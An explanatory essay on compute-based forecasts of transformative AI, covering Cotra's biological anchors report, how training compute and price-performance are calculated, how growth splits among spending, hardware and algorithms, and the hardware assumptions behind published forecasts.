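# Compute forecasts for transformative AI and their dependence on unproven hardware

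## What a compute forecast says and the terms it uses

A compute forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability or economic effect, based on how much computation developers will be able to use to train it. An influential example is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy would match that of the industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined it more sharply as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as today, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25 or so. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a lay summary of the same method, uses the term for AI that could automate essentially all the human work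 behind scientific and technological progress. Such AI might exist for some time before growth figures reflected it, so the forecast date depends on the definition used.

### Why forecasters count computation

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more and better data, and more computation, or "compute". *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays, points out that compute is the easiest of these to quantify. An arithmetic operation is the same unit in any year, while data quality and algorithmic insight have no standard unit.

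Compute's ease of measurement is useful for forecasting only if compute has a substantial effect on AI progress, and part of the evidence that it does is historical. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes in its guide to Cotra's report that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades earlier, but these methods became competitive only once enough compute was available. Studies of "scaling laws" have also found that performance improves in a regular way as training runs grow.

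Cotra treats the date when the compute becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that a lack of suitable data or training environments could delay it past that date, and that a collection of specialised systems might bring it about sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, finds that AI since 2020 has improved largely through bigger data centres, much as the method assumes. But it also finds that Cotra's central date in the 2050s now looks far too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she expected.

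A forecaster who accepts compute as the measure must estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need and in what year some developer will be able to afford that much.

### How much compute: FLOP and orders of magnitude

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) would complete 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day if it never paused, but chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that they reach about a third of their rated speed, which reduces the day's total to 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP.

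Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, xAI's language model. About 174,000 chips, each running at a third of 10^15 FLOP/s, would take 100 days to perform that many operations.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten gives about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Grok 4's figure is 5,000 times as large, a difference of 3.7 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 5,000). Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3, though readers of such forecasts often mistake it for 5.

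Estimates of the requirement span a much wider range than that. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP while growing up. She then adjusted for the inefficiency of human designs, which raises this "lifetime" figure to around 10^28 FLOP. An alternative estimate counts all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems, back to the first neurons, and comes to about 10^41 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

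Cotra gave most weight to a calculation between these extremes. In simplified form it reads:

Training FLOP = F × H × D

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. H is the number of subjective seconds before an attempt at a task yields a signal of success or failure. D is the number of such attempts in training, which rises with the size of the model. If F is 10^16, H is one second and D is, for illustration, 10^15, the product is 10^31 FLOP. If H is instead 10^7 seconds, about four months, the product is 10^38 FLOP. These are the ends of the range Cotra gives for her median, and she calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

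### When it becomes affordable: price-performance, algorithms and effective compute

The effective compute a developer can afford in a given year is its spending multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys and by algorithmic progress since a base year.

Price-performance is the computing performance that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP/s, while its successor costs $40,000 and is twice as fast. Price-performance rises by 50 per cent, from 3.3 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. If a developer rents the older chip for $2 an hour and gets a third of its rated speed, an hour yields 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so a billion dollars buys 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

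Rated speed depends on the number format, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each value. A 16-bit value can take 65,536 states, an 8-bit value 256 and a 4-bit value 16. Values with fewer bits are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. A price-performance series that switches format partway therefore shows a jump that does not come from better transistors.

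Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 the best method needed about 44 times fewer FLOP to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to Astral Codex Ten, measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

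Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. If algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, the billion-dollar run above has an effective compute of 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. Cotra also states her requirement in 2020 terms, so this is the figure to compare with it. Growth rates also multiply. In a comparison of forecasts that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

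To get a date, divide the remaining gap in effective compute by its yearly growth, both measured in orders of magnitude. If the requirement is 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms, the run falls short by a factor of about 1,700, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. Closing that gap takes a little over three years if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and more than six if it grows by half an order.

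### Converting growth rates

Forecasters quote growth as an annual factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude per year. If g is the annual factor, then:

- doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log g
- orders of magnitude per year = log10 g
- ten-year multiple = g^10

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives two of the rates in the table below, one for chip performance per dollar and one for the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their time). The slowest rate is the fall in computing prices that Cotra assumed, and the fastest is the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute.

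| Quantity | Annual factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Ten-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, if prices halve every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 0.12 | 2.5 years | 16 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 54 |
| Frontier training compute since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 9.8 million |
| Effective compute | 10.7 | 1.03 | 3.5 months | 20 billion |

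Small differences in annual growth rates compound. After a decade, a quantity growing 49 per cent a year is more than three times as large as one that started at the same level and grew 32 per cent a year. Epoch AI's estimate of training-compute growth has a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply compute by about 1 million and the upper rate by about 60 million, a sixtyfold difference.

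### What an AI chip consists of

The logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the calculations. It is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, microscopic electronic switches grouped into circuits that add and multiply. Smaller transistors leave room for more circuits, and transistors that use less energy allow more operations from the same amount of electricity. But the die can only work on data that has reached it. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes any computer as logic, memory and the connections between them, and notes that the logic in modern computers is often idle because data arrives too slowly.

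Leading AI chips get their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked vertically and connected to the processor by very wide data paths, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. A processor rated at 10^15 FLOP/s whose memory delivers 2 × 10^12 values per second must perform 500 operations on each value to reach its rated speed. If a task needs only 100 operations per value, the chip runs at a fifth of that speed, and adding transistors would not make the task run faster.

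Packaging joins logic and memory into one unit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages leading AI chips by placing the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Packaging therefore limits how much memory a processor can reach and how quickly.

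Training runs also need links between chips, because thousands of processors share the work and must exchange results at every step. If a step takes 1 second of calculation and 0.25 seconds of exchange, doubling the speed of every chip cuts the step from 1.25 seconds to 0.75. The system becomes only about 1.7 times as fast, because the exchange still takes 0.25 seconds.

Logic transistors are now only one of several costs in producing an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory of this Nvidia chip at $2,900, the packaging at $1,100 and the logic at $900. Halving the cost of the logic would reduce the total by only 7 per cent. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12 per cent of advanced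 logic production. Epoch AI infers that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip output that year.

### Why a trend line is not enough

If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 a year for ten years, it will improve 54-fold. The central difficulty with the hardware part of a compute forecast is that extending the trend doesn't show which technologies would produce that gain, or whether they exist yet.

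Cotra's projection has this gap. She told Filan that hardware had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years and that she "assumed, or guessed" half as many for the next 80. She mentioned optical computing, which uses light in place of electronic signals, as something that might sustain progress. Epoch AI, however, lists the omission of new paradigms such as optical computing among her report's limitations. Both descriptions are fair, because the projection covers decades in which silicon may no longer suffice, but the calculation is the same whichever technology replaces it.

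*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that compute prices are unlikely to keep halving every 2.5 years for half a century. A reader responding to the comment pointed out that the cost of chip factories has also grown exponentially, a pattern known as Rock's law. By the reader's rough extrapolation, factories would absorb the entire output of the world economy by about 2080. That date deserves little trust, but a forecaster who assumes that prices will keep halving should explain why factory costs would stop growing at their past rate.

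This matters more when the forecast date is further away. Astral Codex Ten argues that the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, has turned out to matter little because very capable AI seems likely to arrive first. That is a reasonable answer for early dates. Growth by a factor of 1.49 a year requires a 3.3-fold gain over three years, much of which could come from chips already in production or close to it. Over thirty years, it requires a gain of about 160,000-fold, and no manufacturer's product plans extend that far.

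A forecast that extends beyond those plans relies on technologies that may so far exist only in laboratories. A technology works in a laboratory once researchers have built a device that does what they intended, even if it is only a single device under controlled conditions. Volume manufacture at a competitive cost requires a factory to make such devices in large numbers, get most of them working, and sell them at a price that gives buyers more computation per dollar than the chips they already use.

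Yield, the share of units that work, accounts for much of the distance. If each attempt costs $5,000, a working unit costs about $5,260 at a yield of 95 per cent and $50,000 at 10 per cent. A new device with the lower yield could be three times as fast as an old one with the higher yield and still offer less than a third of its performance per dollar. Yield losses also affect products that established firms already sell in volume. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, had low packaging yields early in production, and a failed package destroys the logic and memory inside it. Epoch AI estimates that these failures add about $1,000 to the cost of each B200, which is more than the logic itself costs, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

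## Splitting compute growth into spending, hardware and algorithms

Effective compute depends on spending, hardware and algorithms. If a chip technology fails, the failure directly slows only hardware progress, so estimating how much a forecast depends on that technology requires separating hardware from the other two factors. Forecasters account for training compute in two ways, and "hardware" means something different in each.

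### Counting dollars and counting machines

One method starts from money:

Training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculates FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's rated speed per dollar of its price, its utilisation (the share of rated speed it achieves in training) and its working life before replacement. The paper assumes 35 per cent utilisation and a two-year working life. "Dollars spent" then means the run's share of the chips' purchase price, so a run that occupies chips for a tenth of their working lives costs a tenth of that price.

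The other method counts machines:

Training compute = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

Both methods give the same total. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, have a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 35 per cent utilisation. Counting machines gives 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds, or 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting dollars starts with the run's share of the chips' price. The run takes up 13.7 per cent of a two-year working life, so it costs $41 million of the $300 million the developer paid. Each chip performs 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP over its life per dollar of its price, so $41 million buys 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

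The methods give different estimates of how much compute growth comes from hardware. If the developer replaces its $30,000 chips with the same number of $40,000 chips that are twice as fast, performance per chip doubles. FLOP per dollar rises only 1.5-fold, and the remaining 1.33-fold is extra spending. Newer AI chips have tended to be both faster and more expensive, so hardware's share of growth is larger when the forecaster counts machines than when the forecaster uses FLOP per dollar.

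In Epoch AI's breakdown of training-compute growth, the number of chips accounts for about 40 per cent of the growth for the top ten models and 48 per cent for the top five. Epoch AI left out utilisation because only 22 of its models had estimates of it. In those models, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 per cent of growth.

### How longer runs get counted twice

If the developer in the example extends the run from 100 days to 200, training compute doubles. In the machine count, only training time changes. In the dollar count, spending doubles from $41 million to $82 million, because the run uses up twice as much of the chips' working lives. A forecaster who multiplies the growth in spending by the growth in training time would conclude that compute had quadrupled.

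The mistake is easy to make because published summaries often give figures from both methods together. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 attributes the growth of training compute to more chips, longer training and better processors, and also reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in spending by a 1.43-fold hardware gain gives the observed fivefold growth in compute. Multiplying by 1.4 as well counts longer training twice and gives sevenfold growth, which would make the projection 5.4 times too high after five years.

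Training time needs its own factor if the dollar figure is the purchase price of the whole computing cluster. A developer that buys $300 million of chips has spent $300 million whether the training run lasts 100 days or 200. Readers therefore need to know whether a forecast's cost figure covers the run or the cluster before they multiply the factors.

### Log shares

Percentage growth rates do not add up when factors multiply. A 250 per cent increase in spending and a 43 per cent increase in FLOP per dollar together produce a 400 per cent increase in compute, and neither percentage is a share of the 400. Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The log share of a factor is:

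Log share = log (growth of the factor) ÷ log (growth of the total)

Epoch AI's November 2026 figures have training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year and training cost 3.5-fold. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves 1.43 for FLOP per dollar. In base-10 logarithms:

- spending: 0.544 ÷ 0.699 = 78 per cent
- hardware: 0.155 ÷ 0.699 = 22 per cent

Each factor's share of the growth is the same over one year or ten if the growth rates hold. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year over the longer period since 2010, again mostly because developers spent more.

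The hardware figure is compute growth divided by cost growth, so it includes anything that raised FLOP per dollar, such as better utilisation, as well as any error in those two growth rates. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. With cost growth fixed at 3.5-fold, hardware's share would be about 10 per cent at the low end and 30 per cent at the high end. The central value of 1.43, a gain of 43 per cent a year, is close to the 49 per cent annual gain in chip price-performance that Epoch AI measures separately, which is somewhat reassuring. But the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020, and Epoch AI gives no starting year for the cost trend.

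Some cost figures cannot provide even that much of a check. Epoch AI's 2023 study calculated the cost of 124 training runs mainly by dividing their compute by a trend in which price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. Dividing compute growth by that study's cost growth therefore just gives back the hardware trend used to calculate the costs. Cost growth also depends on which models are included. In the same study, costs grew about 3.1-fold a year across all systems from 2009 to 2022, but only about 1.6-fold a year among the largest ones since 2015.

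### Adding algorithms

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold (5 × 3), and the log shares become about 46 per cent for spending, 13 per cent for hardware and 41 per cent for algorithms. If they become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 30-fold and the shares are about 37, 10 and 53 per cent.

Hardware contributes the same 1.43-fold gain in all these calculations, and its share falls only because the total grows. Assuming fast algorithmic progress can therefore make hardware look unimportant, and the evidence on algorithmic progress is weaker than the evidence on spending or hardware.

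### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Estimating an annual rate of algorithmic progress requires the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that developers often do not publish their compute and that most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and plot over time the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. The slope is the rate of progress, but it can depend heavily on the level chosen. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tested this on image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). At 60 per cent accuracy, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, a gain of about 2.9-fold a year. At 88 per cent, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of nearly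 250,000-fold a year. Few models reach the highest levels, so a small difference between two of them can determine the slope.

Fitting one statistical model to all the data avoids the choice of a single level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of performance was how well each model predicts the next word in two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N (the adjustable values in the network) and the amount of training data D:

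L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially even when the real ones stay fixed. The best-fitting growth rates measure how much less of each input newer methods need. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the gains in N and D multiply. If each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

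Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold growth a year, which other authors usually round to threefold. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They compared about 90 versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months. According to the Epoch AI essay, a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate at threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

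The versions may all share a bias despite their agreement. Developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The model also assumes that all developers' algorithms are equally good at any date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could change the rate substantially in either direction, and the Epoch AI essay accepts that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

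Text prediction is also an incomplete measure of what current models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks instead. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. They then related capability C to training compute F:

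C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k required models that differed in compute but not in method. Three families of four models each had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

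This estimate depends on very few models. LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. A lower k means that extra compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the calculation attributes more of it to algorithms. Statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between onefold (no progress) and 50-fold a year. Given Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and cost, the log share of algorithms could therefore be anything from zero to 71 per cent.

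### Catching up and moving the frontier

Studies of how quickly developers match an existing capability give much higher figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It then fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

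The median slope was a 16-fold gain a year. The author also calculated a weighted average, using judgement to give some score levels more weight, and got about 60-fold. After considering other studies, the author expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Individual lines can give absurd results. One score level in the data implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year. In another example, from the Epoch AI essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that improvement would amount to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The median is less sensitive to such cases than the average, so 16-fold is the more dependable of the two MIRI figures.

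Catch-up progress is nonetheless a poor input for a forecast of the first transformative AI. Later developers can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. But that figure, like most such figures, excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but does not help the leading developer exceed it. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models they knew to be distilled from their 2025 estimate, which makes their sixfold figure more relevant to the frontier despite its wide range.

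The Epoch AI essay's own guess is tenfold progress a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. This includes improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. None of the studies captures these improvements fully, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training. The essay also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used about the same amount of training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies twofold to fivefold progress a year. Several-fold annual progress is well supported, but the evidence does not justify a single number.

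### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates describe algorithmic progress as a function of time, but recent experiments suggest that much of it depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so some of the improvements evidently overlap.

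A 7.9-fold gain is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate implies for roughly the same period. To look for the missing progress, Gundlach and colleagues compared how two kinds of network, LSTMs and Transformers, improve as they grow. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one word at a time, while the Transformer, which replaced it, processes many words in parallel. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times to match a stronger one.

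This widening gap is what different scaling exponents would produce. Suppose that, above some minimum, the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−p) as compute C grows, and the new method's error falls in proportion to C^(−q), where q is larger than p. The compute saved by the new method is then:

Efficiency gain = constant × C^(q ÷ p − 1)

If q is 1.25 times p, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, the gain grows tenfold even if nobody invents anything new.

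Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they credit the switch to Transformers with a 352-fold gain. A better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds 3.7-fold, and the improvements that do not depend on scale add 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that total progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

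They also show that the measured rate depends on the model chosen as a baseline. They considered a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63 per cent rate is assuming that developers will keep training larger models, which the forecast already counts as growth in compute.

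The weakness of this evidence is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold gain comes from extending the fitted curves by several orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total would differ, but the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the progress. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

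Better training data may be another hidden contributor, alongside scale. The Epoch AI essay notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years later, have broadly similar designs. Yet tenfold annual progress would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. The essay argues that better data probably explains much of such gains, and an experiment from September 2026 supports this. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

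Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. When Patel and Han changed data and recipe together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. They caution that these runs were too small to show the main benefit of many new methods, which is to keep very large runs stable and within memory and bandwidth limits. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models.

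The table combines each estimate of algorithmic progress with Epoch AI's growth rates of fivefold for training compute and 3.5-fold for cost.

| Source of the algorithmic estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Spending share | Hardware share | Algorithm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 61% | 17% | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 53% | 15% | 32% |
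| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Epoch AI essay | Author's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 60 | 22% | 6% | 72% |

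The rows for threefold and sixfold progress are the most useful for forecasting frontier models, because the two lowest rates come from experiments far below frontier scale and the two highest apply to developers who are catching up. The threefold and sixfold figures still include gains that depend on scale, so algorithmic progress might slow if training compute grew more slowly. Hardware would then matter more than its 10 to 13 per cent share implies.

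### Common errors

A log share describes how growth divided up, though people often read it as a statement about causes. Hardware's share of training-compute growth is 22 per cent, but its gain of 1.43-fold a year compounds to 8.5-fold over six years. Without that gain, the same budgets would buy only about 12 per cent as much compute, rather than the 78 per cent that the share might suggest. The budgets would also have been different. Some developers might have spent more to make up the loss, while others might have decided that large training runs were no longer worth the money.

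Each factor's share also depends on what is being divided. For 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimates a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and roughly a million-fold gain from compute, which makes the log share of algorithms 42 per cent. They also calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding each factor over every order in which the factors could be added. By that method, algorithms produced 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in text prediction, and larger models and datasets produced the rest. The log share divides the growth in effective compute, while the Shapley value divides the fall in prediction error, so the two percentages are not estimates of the same quantity.

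Another error is to treat algorithms and hardware as independent. Researchers design algorithms for the chips they have. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises the Transformer's attention calculation so that it finishes sooner with the same number of operations. This raises utilisation, so the software improvement appears as a hardware gain when progress is measured in FLOP per dollar. Methods tuned to current chips may also not suit a very different device. Suppose a new kind of processor offers three times the FLOP per dollar but cannot run methods that had made training four times as efficient. Effective compute per dollar would fall by a quarter.

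Forecasters also confuse the price of a chip with the cost of making it. Suppose a chip costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000, and its successor is twice as fast, costs $8,000 to make and sells for $48,000. Performance per dollar of manufacturing cost rises 1.6-fold, but the buyer gets only 1.33 times as much performance per dollar because the seller takes the rest as profit. A forecast that multiplies developers' budgets by the 1.6-fold gain overstates the compute they can buy. A developer that moves from rented chips to its own can also report more FLOP per dollar with no improvement in technology. Epoch AI's 2023 study notes that Google may pay less for an hour on its own chips than its cloud customers do, although Google also paid to develop them.

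Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of using AI models to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked only at models that any company can download and run, whose prices should be closer to cost. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining gain was about threefold a year. This matches the usual estimate for training, but it measures inference, the running of a finished model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such matches as confirmation, and attributes the inference gain mostly to distillation. Distillation produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train the first model with a new capability.

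## Finding the hardware assumptions in published forecasts

Every compute forecast contains a hardware forecast, even if its author spends little time on it. The hardware forecast consists of the starting price-performance, its growth rate, any ceiling on it, and the technologies the author expects to cause the growth. A reader can use these to work out how large a hardware gain the compute forecast depends on and how much of that gain the author attributes to specific technologies.

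Four forecasts show how much the items can vary. Cotra's 2020 report derives its compute requirement from the human brain. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) builds on hers and models how AI speeds up research as it takes over part of the work. Its endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can readily perform almost all cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model needs before its scientific writing is hard to tell from an expert's. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the world's stock of AI chips to the end of 2027 and supports AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

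### Starting price-performance

Readers can compare starting values only after converting them to FLOP per dollar. The conversion requires a year, a type of price (retail, rental or ownership), a number format and a utilisation rate.

Cotra's spreadsheet starts from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. In 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18, a factor of 9.5. Hadshar lists three reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference, but its successor, the A100, offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had raised utilisation from about a third to about half. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by 6 to 13.5.

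At Cotra's rate, a factor of 9.5 equals about eight years of progress. Only the A100 correction reflects a better chip. The discount affects price, and better software can raise utilisation on chips a developer already owns.

Davidson notes in his report that an A100 costs $1 an hour to rent and achieves about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. He uses these figures to estimate that a computation as large as the human brain's would cost $10 an hour, so they show the price level he had in mind but may differ from the exact input to his model.

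Epoch AI assumes 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, based on a top chip that costs $5,000. If that chip had a working life of three years, it would run at only about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fifth of Davidson's figure for the A100. This is probably because the underlying data count 32-bit operations, while AI training mostly uses shorter number formats.

Dean puts the total cost of ownership in 2025 at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. That works out to about 10^18 FLOP per dollar at his utilisation rate of 40 per cent and an assumed working life of two years, or twice as much with a four-year life.

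Such conventions can affect a price-performance estimate more than years of technical progress. Hadshar found that a separate Epoch AI estimate for 2023 already exceeded Cotra's revised figure for 2025. That estimate must therefore have been about ten times the value in the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI also produced for 2023.

### Growth rates

The 2.5-year halving of compute prices is Cotra's own input. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for it. Moore's law had implied that performance doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but from about 2008 to 2018 FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative and probably a sign of diminishing returns. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, and an adviser told her that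 the A100 was a large improvement. She settled on a rate between the two.

The comment's author considers the argument from the older trend weak and the argument from the A100 weaker still, because a single chip is little evidence about the next half-century. The author gives only a 20 per cent chance that progress will speed up within 20 years and hold its new pace for another 30. A reader replied that AI developers buy specialised chips and use shorter number formats, so the price they pay for computing could fall faster than the price of computing in general. The measured gain of 49 per cent a year for AI chips since 2023 supports the reader, but the period is too short to settle what happens by 2070.

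Cotra described her hardware forecasts as the ones ["most likely to be knowably mistaken"](S6) and trusted them only until about 2040.

Hadshar, who reproduces these remarks, also quotes Cotra's admission that she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts.

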